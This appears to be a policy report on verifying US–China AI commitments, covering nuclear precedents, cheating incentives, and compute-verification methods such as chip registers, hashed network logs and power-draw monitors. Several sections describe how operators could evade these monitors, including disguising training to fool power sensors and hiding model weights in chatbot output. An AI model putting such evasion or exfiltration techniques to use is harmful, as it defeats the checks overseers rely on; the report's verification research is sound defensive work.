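Clinton and Jiang announced on June 27, 1998 that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. This is the closest American–Chinese precedent for the recent AI promises, because it concerned how a government operates its weapons rather than how many it has. It was also, in effect, a promise about software, since a missile's target is data in a computer that nobody can read from outside.

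Clinton said the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reported that China had previously insisted on an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but that Clinton said he had not changed the American position, so Beijing had apparently dropped its condition.

The United States had made a similar detargeting arrangement with Russia in 1994. Three of the four types of American strategic missile then carried no target data. The fourth, the Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point, so its crews aimed it at the open ocean. Crews could restore the original targets in seconds to minutes, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting*. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the pact purely symbolic because the missiles kept their wartime targets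 in computer memory.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997), supporters of detargeting replied that even a symbolic step showed better relations, and that a missile launched by accident would at least miss its wartime target. But Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, warned that the computer on a Russian missile fired by accident might automatically switch back to the wartime target.

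Neither China nor the United States has publicly abandoned the 1998 promise not to aim nuclear weapons at each other, even after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. In January 2022, the two countries and the three other nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty reaffirmed in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022) that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or any other country.

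That record provides little evidence of whether anyone has kept the promise. With p at zero, the only reason to keep it is that breaking it brings no benefit. In peacetime the benefit is almost zero, because a crew can restore a removed target within minutes. In a crisis those minutes could matter, and either side could secretly put the targets back.

A rule requiring human approval for major attacks would be a greater military burden, because it would slow an army throughout a war. The 1998 promise is also better documented publicly than the Shenzhen rule. Jiang announced it himself, according to the transcript on govinfo (1998), the US government's document site, whereas China has not published the rule that Bessent described.

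At the same summit, the two countries agreed on practices for visits to check how American high-technology exports were used in China, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Beijing was therefore willing to accept some foreign checks on its territory when American technology was involved.

### Why inspectors can see too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals so rarely limit their weapons, even when an arms race costs both of them so much. A government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere, but inspectors who see enough to verify an agreement may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Rivals can't reach a deal if no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

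Iraq is their most striking example. By 1996, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons of mass destruction programs, but he still obstructed inspections of his palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The same offices that had concealed the weapons programs also protected Saddam personally. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. American officials could easily make the same mistake if China refused to let inspectors into an AI laboratory.

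Governments can resist inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. A Chinese laboratory might likewise keep inspectors out to hide that it had fewer working chips than Washington believed.

Coe and Vaynman turn this reasoning into a more detailed version of p × L > G. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an unfinished project. They assume that everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately, so

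p = λ + τ(1 − λ)

L is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat would forfeit. G is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the weapon, minus the cost of trying to build it. (This leaves out a small discount for future payoffs.)

Suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of success, the weapon is worth 500 points and the attempt uses up 10. Then G is 0.1 × 500 − 10, or 40 points. If the other side detects 20 percent of unfinished projects, p is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.28. With L at 100 points, the expected loss is 28 points, which is less than G, so the government cheats. If inspections raise detection to 80 percent, p rises to 0.82 and the expected loss to 82 points, so the government complies.

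AI fits this model badly in two ways. First, a laboratory could finish a powerful AI system and keep it secret, so completing it would not expose the cheating. In the first example, that would lower p from 0.28 to about 0.2. Second, arming in the model is a waste that both sides would like to avoid, whereas much AI development earns money and has civilian benefits. The losses from a limit might therefore exceed the savings, leaving no benefit to share.

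Governments may also not want arms control for the reasons the theory assumes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds all three in Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, the other main part of SALT I. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That argument works if the rival will concede superiority in negotiations, but China is unlikely to sign an agreement that confirms an American lead in AI.

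### Technology that looks civilian

Vaynman and Volpe examine why some technologies are easier to control than others. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies they studied.

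| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied mainly on intelligence |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has a major arms-control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for two decades.

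The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how negotiations fail in the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In negotiations in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose sensitive information about American satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

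Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the dead zone too. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and inspectors might have to examine its inner workings to tell which it is being used for. They suggest that governments limit what others do with such technology instead of what they own. But a government can then respond only after the damage is done.

Even limits on behavior need something observable if other countries are to check compliance. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and other countries have since made the same promise, though China has not. A good radar can detect the debris from such a test, but the damage from an air strike doesn't show whether a human approved it.

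The theory may not hold in every case. It rests on the two researchers' own judgments about 24 technologies, and hostile relations also helped cause some of the talks they studied to fail. Still, Washington and Beijing have not agreed to limit any AI system since the researchers published the theory in 2023. They have instead discussed behavior, such as who decides to launch a weapon and whether one side warns the other about an accident.

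### How the AI promises compare

The table applies the cheating condition to the main AI commitments. The estimates are rough, but the differences between the rows are large.

| Commitment | Chance of detecting a breach | Loss if caught | Gain from a breach | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear decisions (Lima, 2024) | Very low | Some trust | Small now, but larger for a state that fears a first strike | 1998 promise on targeting |
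| AI Dialogue (Washington, 2026) | Almost certain, since absence is obvious | Small | Small | Regular talks among five nuclear powers |
| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | High for an unanswered message, low for a hidden accident | Trust in later warnings | Avoiding embarrassment or sanctions | Washington–Moscow hotline |
| Human involvement in major operations (Shenzhen, 2026) | Very low | Very small, since China has not published the rule | Small in peacetime, possibly large in war | 2015 cyber pledge |

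The Lima statement will probably hold for now, because neither government wants a machine to launch its nuclear weapons. The dialogue is easy to continue but may achieve little. The five nuclear powers have held regular talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The Shenzhen rule is the weakest. Suppose the United States had a 2 percent chance of proving a Chinese violation, and China would lose 100 points if it were proved. China's expected loss would be 2 points, so almost any military advantage would be worth more. The rule would restrain the United States just as weakly. Calling it a treaty would not change this much unless the treaty also made violations easier to detect or their consequences more severe.

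### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Private companies develop most advanced AI, so governments control it less directly than the nuclear weapons they own. A president can order the air force to destroy a missile but may have to persuade, pay or sue a company. Arms control has dealt with private industry before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in many countries, including the United States and China. Vaynman and Volpe note that companies pressed negotiators to limit these inspections to protect trade secrets.

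Perry World House sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because some standards and testing methods are already public and negotiators can refer to them. That would help with a shared list of safety tests, but not much with military systems, whose tests are secret, or with a company's unreleased models.

AI also changes much faster than missiles do, so an agreement might be out of date before officials finish writing it. Perry World House replies that how fast armed forces adopt AI matters more than how fast laboratories improve it. Armed forces adopt it slowly because they have to train people and change their procedures, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. This argument is convincing for a rule on who approves an air strike, which doesn't depend on the model involved, but much less so for limits on advanced models, where a list of dangerous abilities might need revision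 every few months.

Software is also easy to copy, so a promise to delete a model would be worth very little by itself. A company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The 1998 promise had the same flaw, since crews could restore the targets they had removed. By contrast, replacing the INF missiles that American and Soviet crews destroyed would have taken a factory and several years. The best response is to control something harder to copy, such as the machines that run the software, or to limit how people use the software.

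Finally, China has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. According to Liang, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February 2026 that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. If China won't discuss missiles, which satellites can count, it may seem unlikely to accept limits on AI.

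China's position may have softened a little. Xi's published remarks for the Shenzhen meeting with Trump and Putin did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News on the morning of the meeting that the Chinese respond to American requests by asking the United States to cut 2,000 weapons, so Beijing may still be making the demand in private. Vedomosti reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there was no basis yet for formal disarmament talks among the three countries.

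China's reasons for refusing nuclear limits apply only partly to AI. It has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so equal cuts would leave it behind. The gap in AI is much smaller, and a rule about human control does not freeze the two countries' relative positions. China also accepted the Lima statement four months after suspending nuclear talks. But Beijing could reasonably see a cap on computing power as a way to make the American lead permanent.

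### Steps without a treaty

Governments can sometimes avoid long negotiations by acting first and inviting the other side to follow. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup in August, and Bush worried about who would control its weapons. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

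The two sides removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty. A negotiated agreement would probably have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. But acting quickly meant going without inspections or exchanges of detailed data, and American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it promised. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms-control official, called Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, Liang reported.

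The 1991 initiatives worked as well as they did because both armies had less use for these weapons after the Cold War and so lost little by giving them up. Washington and Beijing could take similar steps on AI where they have little to lose. China could publish its own version of the 2022 American policy on nuclear decisions. Either government could announce that its automated cyber defenses will not enter foreign networks without a person's approval. It could promise to keep this rule for a year and renew it if the other side adopts the same one.

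Either government could reverse course if it believed the other was cheating, which makes the first move less risky. But such steps do not suit limits that would put a country at a serious disadvantage if it observed them alone. An American president might suspend automated counterattacks for a year to see whether China did the same, but would be very unlikely to pause the best American laboratories for that reason.

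## Checking limits on how large AI models are trained and used

Trump and Xi have not agreed to limit how large an AI model their countries' companies may train, and neither is likely to without a way to check that the other is complying. Researchers have worked out several ways to check compliance, and some researchers began testing equipment in 2026.

### Why the proposals start with chips

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model. Data and algorithms can fit on a pocket-sized drive, but the chips for a large model fill a building, draw a lot of power and need cooling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and that the number of operations in a training run is a rough measure of what the model can do.

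Inspectors at a handful of factories could count most new AI chips as they are made, because few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. A full count would also need access to the Chinese factories that make AI chips for Huawei and other domestic companies.

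### How much hardware a large training run needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N is the number used per token.

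Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra obligations ten times lower, at 10^25.

If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what developers get from Nvidia's H100, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time.

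Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 32,000 would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes. Running them for 90 days would use about 69 gigawatt-hours.

Satellites would probably spot an undisguised site of that size. A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but it has large cooling equipment, which is rare on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones.

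But a satellite cannot show what the chips are doing. By one estimate the two researchers cite, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023. Electricity records would reveal a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. The 137 mines the US government has identified average 75 megawatts each. China would also have to hand over its grid records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

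### Six layers of checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of the basic design. Chips would save traces of their computations, developers would keep records that explained the traces, and governments would track chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a developer declared was genuine and within the rules, and that the developer had left nothing out. Each layer could eventually make these checks alone, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

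### Chip registers

A register would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors could check it by sampling. If a fraction f of the chips are missing from their declared locations and inspectors look for n of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose China declared a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them, or 3.2 percent, to another site. Checking 100 of the declared chips at random would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the move.

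An operator might put a broken or fake chip in the empty slot, so inspectors would need identification marks that are hard to copy and would have to switch on some of the chips. A register also would not reveal chips that nobody entered in it.

### Site declarations and inspections

Each government would declare its large AI data centers, and inspectors would compare the number of chips inside with the declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants, including during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers and using tamper-evident cameras to monitor the chips between visits.

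Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Governments may also hesitate to use a similar power in an AI agreement, since an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and reveal what its intelligence agencies had been watching.

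A violator could hide the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. It could also keep them in a declared data center and lie about what they are used for, which an inspector would not detect by counting racks.

### Network monitoring

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, because each handles only part of the calculation. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between the chips, could record a random sample of this traffic to check against the declared work. The two governments could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could run finished models but would be slow at training large new ones.

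Network taps that capture all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment right next to the chips, according to Baker and colleagues. Taps farther away are easier to install but capture less. Encryption would defeat either kind unless the operator shared the keys.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data center's connections to the outside world. The operator could still train a secret model inside but would have trouble getting it out.

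### Tamper-evident logs

The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed would turn the data crossing the boundary into hashes, short strings of characters that change completely if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, which reveal nothing useful about a company's model. Months later, they could pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them, which the operator would reveal only inside a secure computing facility. A false record would produce the wrong hash. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random requests would have a 96 percent chance of catching a false record.

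Glass splitters in the fiber-optic cables would give each country a copy of the signals. Each could then check the other's equipment without being able to interfere, and neither would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied.

An operator might still smuggle out a secret model by hiding it in ordinary chatbot answers. Repeating the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and software that made the answers exactly repeatable would remove most of the problem, though guards would still have to stop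 employees from carrying the model out on a drive.

### Re-running samples of declared training

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody has changed a record since it was created, but the record may have been false from the start. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, and the developer keeps the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors can then repeat part of the training and check whether it produces the saved copies.

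Repeating the whole example run would take another 32,000 chips for 90 days, while repeating a random 1 percent of it would take 3,200 chips for nine days. Short samples are also easier to compare. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two complete runs with different random starting points produce different, equally valid models, whereas a few steps from a recorded starting point give almost the same result each time.

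If a check repeats the training and accepts a result that almost matches the original, a cheat could hide changes within the permitted difference. *OVIG* (2026) notes that bit-for-bit repetition is hard to achieve on systems that developers have optimized for speed. Mathematical proofs that the training took place as described would be more rigorous, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models. A developer might also invent a plausible training history for a model that it had really trained on banned data, and researchers are still working on tests for such forgeries.

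Companies would not want foreign inspectors to hold their data while repeating the training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a neutral data center that both countries would build and guard together. The developer would supply its data to the center, which would release only the verdict.

### Power meters and hidden training

An operator could declare one training run accurately and carry out another on the same chips at night. Re-running the declared work would not reveal the second run, but the chips' electricity use might.

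Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor onto the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and could tell training from everything else with 97 percent accuracy. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent under one disguise, in which the chip trained a small add-on to a model amid other work. Adding a rule to detect the moments when the model was updated raised detection to at least 98 percent.

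In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU while it was idle or running a finished model, and programmed a monitor to raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson therefore did not have to predict every way training could be disguised. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

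The monitor's weak point was the set of recordings of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. When training made up about 5 percent of these recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of disguised training. It still detected ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips closely while making the first recordings. The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than the one in the 32,000-chip example.

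A meter on a whole data center would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that detects this pattern. The simulated meter identified at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data.

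They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step enormously. It concealed up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If that held for the example run, the 32,000 chips would need about six to eleven months instead of three. However, nobody has tested the monitoring method on a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off a false alarm.

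### Checks built into the chips

Many AI chips already measure their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to 43 percent when the training was disguised in the most effective way. An operator who controls the software could also send inspectors false readings.

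More ambitious designs would build enforcement into the chip. Ansari describes one in which small security circuits store an allowance that shrinks with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new license. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Licensing would work even on a chip in a secret data center, where inspectors could not install a meter or a network tap.

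The main danger is hacking. Chip companies have a poor record on security features, and in 2020 a graduate student broke one of Intel's with a laptop. Buyers would also have to trust the designer. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so an American designer could not fully prove to China that a licensing circuit had no other purpose.

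Some chips already offer a more modest feature, confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic to evaluate a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues warn that current versions are probably hackable, so they are better suited to cooperating companies than to governments determined to cheat.

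### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that meters can't detect, such as an order to falsify records. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, not including builders and most suppliers. Any of these people might disclose what they know. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, track equipment purchases and recruit sources.

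Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. An American program for reporting financial crimes pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants.

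A government could respond by limiting a secret project to a small, loyal group and watching them closely. This gets easier as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people need to know about it. Claude already writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing, so staff numbers from the GPT-4 era may be of little use for estimating how many people a secret project would need.

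### Readiness and cost

| Check | Readiness | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Feasible for new chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | Old chips need separate tracing |
| Network gateway with hashed logs | A design; nobody has built the full device | A small team of engineers for a few months to build a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| Re-running samples | Possible for short stretches; tests for forged records are unfinished | A separate, jointly secured set of computers |
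| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites | Possibly millions of sensors for precise results, according to Baker and colleagues |
| New security features in chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread widely, according to Ansari | $120 billion to replace 4 million chips at $30,000 each, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available now | Relatively cheap |

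Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on the work done inside data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might need only months to produce devices that sit outside the chips. The 2026 experiments support some of that optimism, but a successful prototype would be useful mainly for learning how skilled opponents would break it.

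A serious effort to develop verification methods would cost far more than funders have spent so far. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of verification hardware, about the price of 137 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2025, funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for chip-related methods.

### Hidden chips and scattered sites

Smuggled and unregistered chips are the biggest gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary small buyers, though, and a cheat would have to secretly gather 32,000 of them for one such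 run.

The two researchers could not rule out a data center with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding it. The example run falls within that range. Satellites would therefore give Washington or Beijing good evidence about the other's ordinary data centers, but not about a site that a capable intelligence service was trying to hide.

A cheat could also split the work among many small sites. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each would draw about one megawatt per site and could use the kind of cooling equipment found in a hospital or supermarket. A group of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Training across distant sites is harder because the connections are slower, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will solve most of this problem. However, spreading out the chips would not remove them from a register, and it would involve more landlords,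 technicians and delivery drivers who might notice something.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A limit of 10^26 operations would become less useful as developers found ways to get the same abilities with less compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a particular ability, the training run in the example would need 16,000 chips. Another halving would reduce that to 8,000 chips, which draw about 8 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The run would also be within the legal limit.

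Negotiators could lower the threshold, but they would have to monitor many more companies. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Using the same chips for 90 days, a developer would need 320 of them to reach the lowest limit and 320,000 to reach the highest.

Research into better algorithms is even harder to monitor. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. But researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works in a large model, so inspectors would be more likely to notice that stage.

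*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if two rivals pause advanced AI but keep acquiring compute. The more chips a country has, the faster it can secretly reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In one example, both sides have reason to keep cooperating for 18.9 months. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it is close to Ansari's shortest estimate of how long companies will need to develop new security features for chips. An agreement that relied on those features might therefore break down before they were ready, unless it also slowed the growth of compute.

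Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last forever. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

### Running models, and weights already public

A limit on training would not restrict how much compute developers use to run the finished model. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. At the speed in the example, the 32,000 chips could in theory produce about 6.4 million tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters, though memory limits would lower this. The developer could use the chips to let the model spend more tokens on hard problems, write training material for its successor or run thousands of AI systems as researchers.

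Power readings could show that the chips were running a model but not whether it was processing customers' requests or designing a cyberattack. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to check samples of the model's inputs and outputs, perhaps with an automated system in a neutral data center. Scher also suggests restricting chips to approved models. Both measures would intrude much more on companies and their customers than a limit on training would.

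None of these proposals offers a way to recall a model whose weights are already public. This is a serious gap in any deal with China, because Chinese companies rely on open releases. Anyone can adapt such a model with relatively little computing. For example, training a trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, which about 170 chips can do in a day.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

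Checks by satellites and spies need no agreement, because neither government could stop the other from using them. The United States could accept registers of civilian chips fairly easily, because its officials already want to know where American chips go. China might resist giving Washington a register that showed which companies depended on American chips and how many chips China's own factories could make.

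China would be even less likely to accept American-designed controls inside its chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A simple power meter that engineers from both countries had built and taken apart would be easier to trust.

American companies would object to Chinese inspectors near their models' weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. Hashed logs and a neutral data center would reduce the risk of exposing the weights, provided the security worked.

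Whistleblower programs would cause problems for both governments. Beijing would treat an employee who reported a secret laboratory to American officials as a spy, and Washington would be unlikely to let Chinese officials question staff with security clearances. Each government could more easily protect employees who reported to its own authorities, but this would do little good if that government had ordered the cheating.

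The United States and China would probably both insist on exempting computers that their armed forces and intelligence agencies use. A government could then move its banned training onto exempt computers. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of data centers in containers, which inspectors would check and seal before the owner moved them to a secret location. Engineers have not yet shown that the monitoring would still work after the move.

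Despite these objections, Washington has a reason to care about verification. Cankaya and colleagues note that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Reliable checks would partly address that worry.

The two governments could start testing verification methods before agreeing on any limit. Each could put power meters on one civilian data center, invite the other's engineers to examine the equipment, and pay a team to try to hide training from the meters. They would learn which methods worked without revealing a model's weights or slowing a laboratory down.

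## Checking that a human made a military decision

The Lima rule on nuclear weapons and the rule on major military operations that Bessent described after Shenzhen are much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a human decision leaves no trace like the power use that can reveal a training run.

### Why software is harder to inspect than chips

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that a drone might already find, track and rank targets by itself and need only a person's signal to attack. Removing the need for that signal could be as simple as flipping a software switch. An article in Lawfare notes that secret uranium enrichment needs halls full of centrifuges, whereas autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remote-controlled weapon.

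A government can also change the setting quickly. A drone could download a 50-megabyte update in 40 seconds at 10 megabits a second, while moving 32,000 chips out of a declared data center would take a convoy of trucks. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a government could update its weapons as soon as the inspectors left.

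A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would avoid this problem, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann, in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), did not expect those countries to give them up soon.

Secrecy is another obstacle, especially for nuclear forces. An inspector who learned how orders reach China's missile crews would also learn how to interrupt them. CNAS notes that a country probably could not observe whether a rival was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. An American government commission on AI, which Altmann quotes, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

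Gubrud and Altmann were a little more hopeful, because a useful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in autonomous mode, which is difficult to hide. Detecting these tests would help enforce a ban on owning such weapons, but it does little to enforce the Shenzhen rule, which lets both countries own and test them and restricts only how commanders use them.

### What each side could show the other

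Exchanging written doctrine would be the easiest step. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) cautions that each country has its own idea of human control. One country may mean that a machine waits for approval, while another may mean that a person watches and can interrupt it. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends voluntary exchanges on principles of human control. For nuclear decisions, it proposes that leaders at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

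Such documents would prove what a government tells its officers to do, but not whether the officers do it. The documents would still make a breach easier to recognize, because a rival could compare an officer's conduct with a written standard.

The European Leadership Network also proposes advance notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. If the two armed forces invited observers, a crew could show that its drones hold fire until an operator confirms the target and that they fly home when an instructor cuts the radio link. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls such efforts "demonstrative verification".

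Observers could also measure how long operators take to check each target. If each check takes 40 seconds, ten operators can approve 900 targets an hour, so a later attack on 5,000 separate targets in an hour would raise doubts about whether operators had checked them all. But a demonstration proves only that the crew and software can behave properly while being watched. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem to malware that stays inactive in a test environment and attacks once it reaches a real target.

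Inspectors could learn more by looking inside a weapon, and they might not need to read all its software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests that a drone's owner let them inspect only the part that releases weapons. Inspectors would assume that AI ran everything else and check whether any of it could give the order to fire. To prevent that, engineers could leave out the wires between the release mechanism and the rest of the drone, or install a software checkpoint that accepts target coordinates from the navigation program but the order to fire only from an operator's console.

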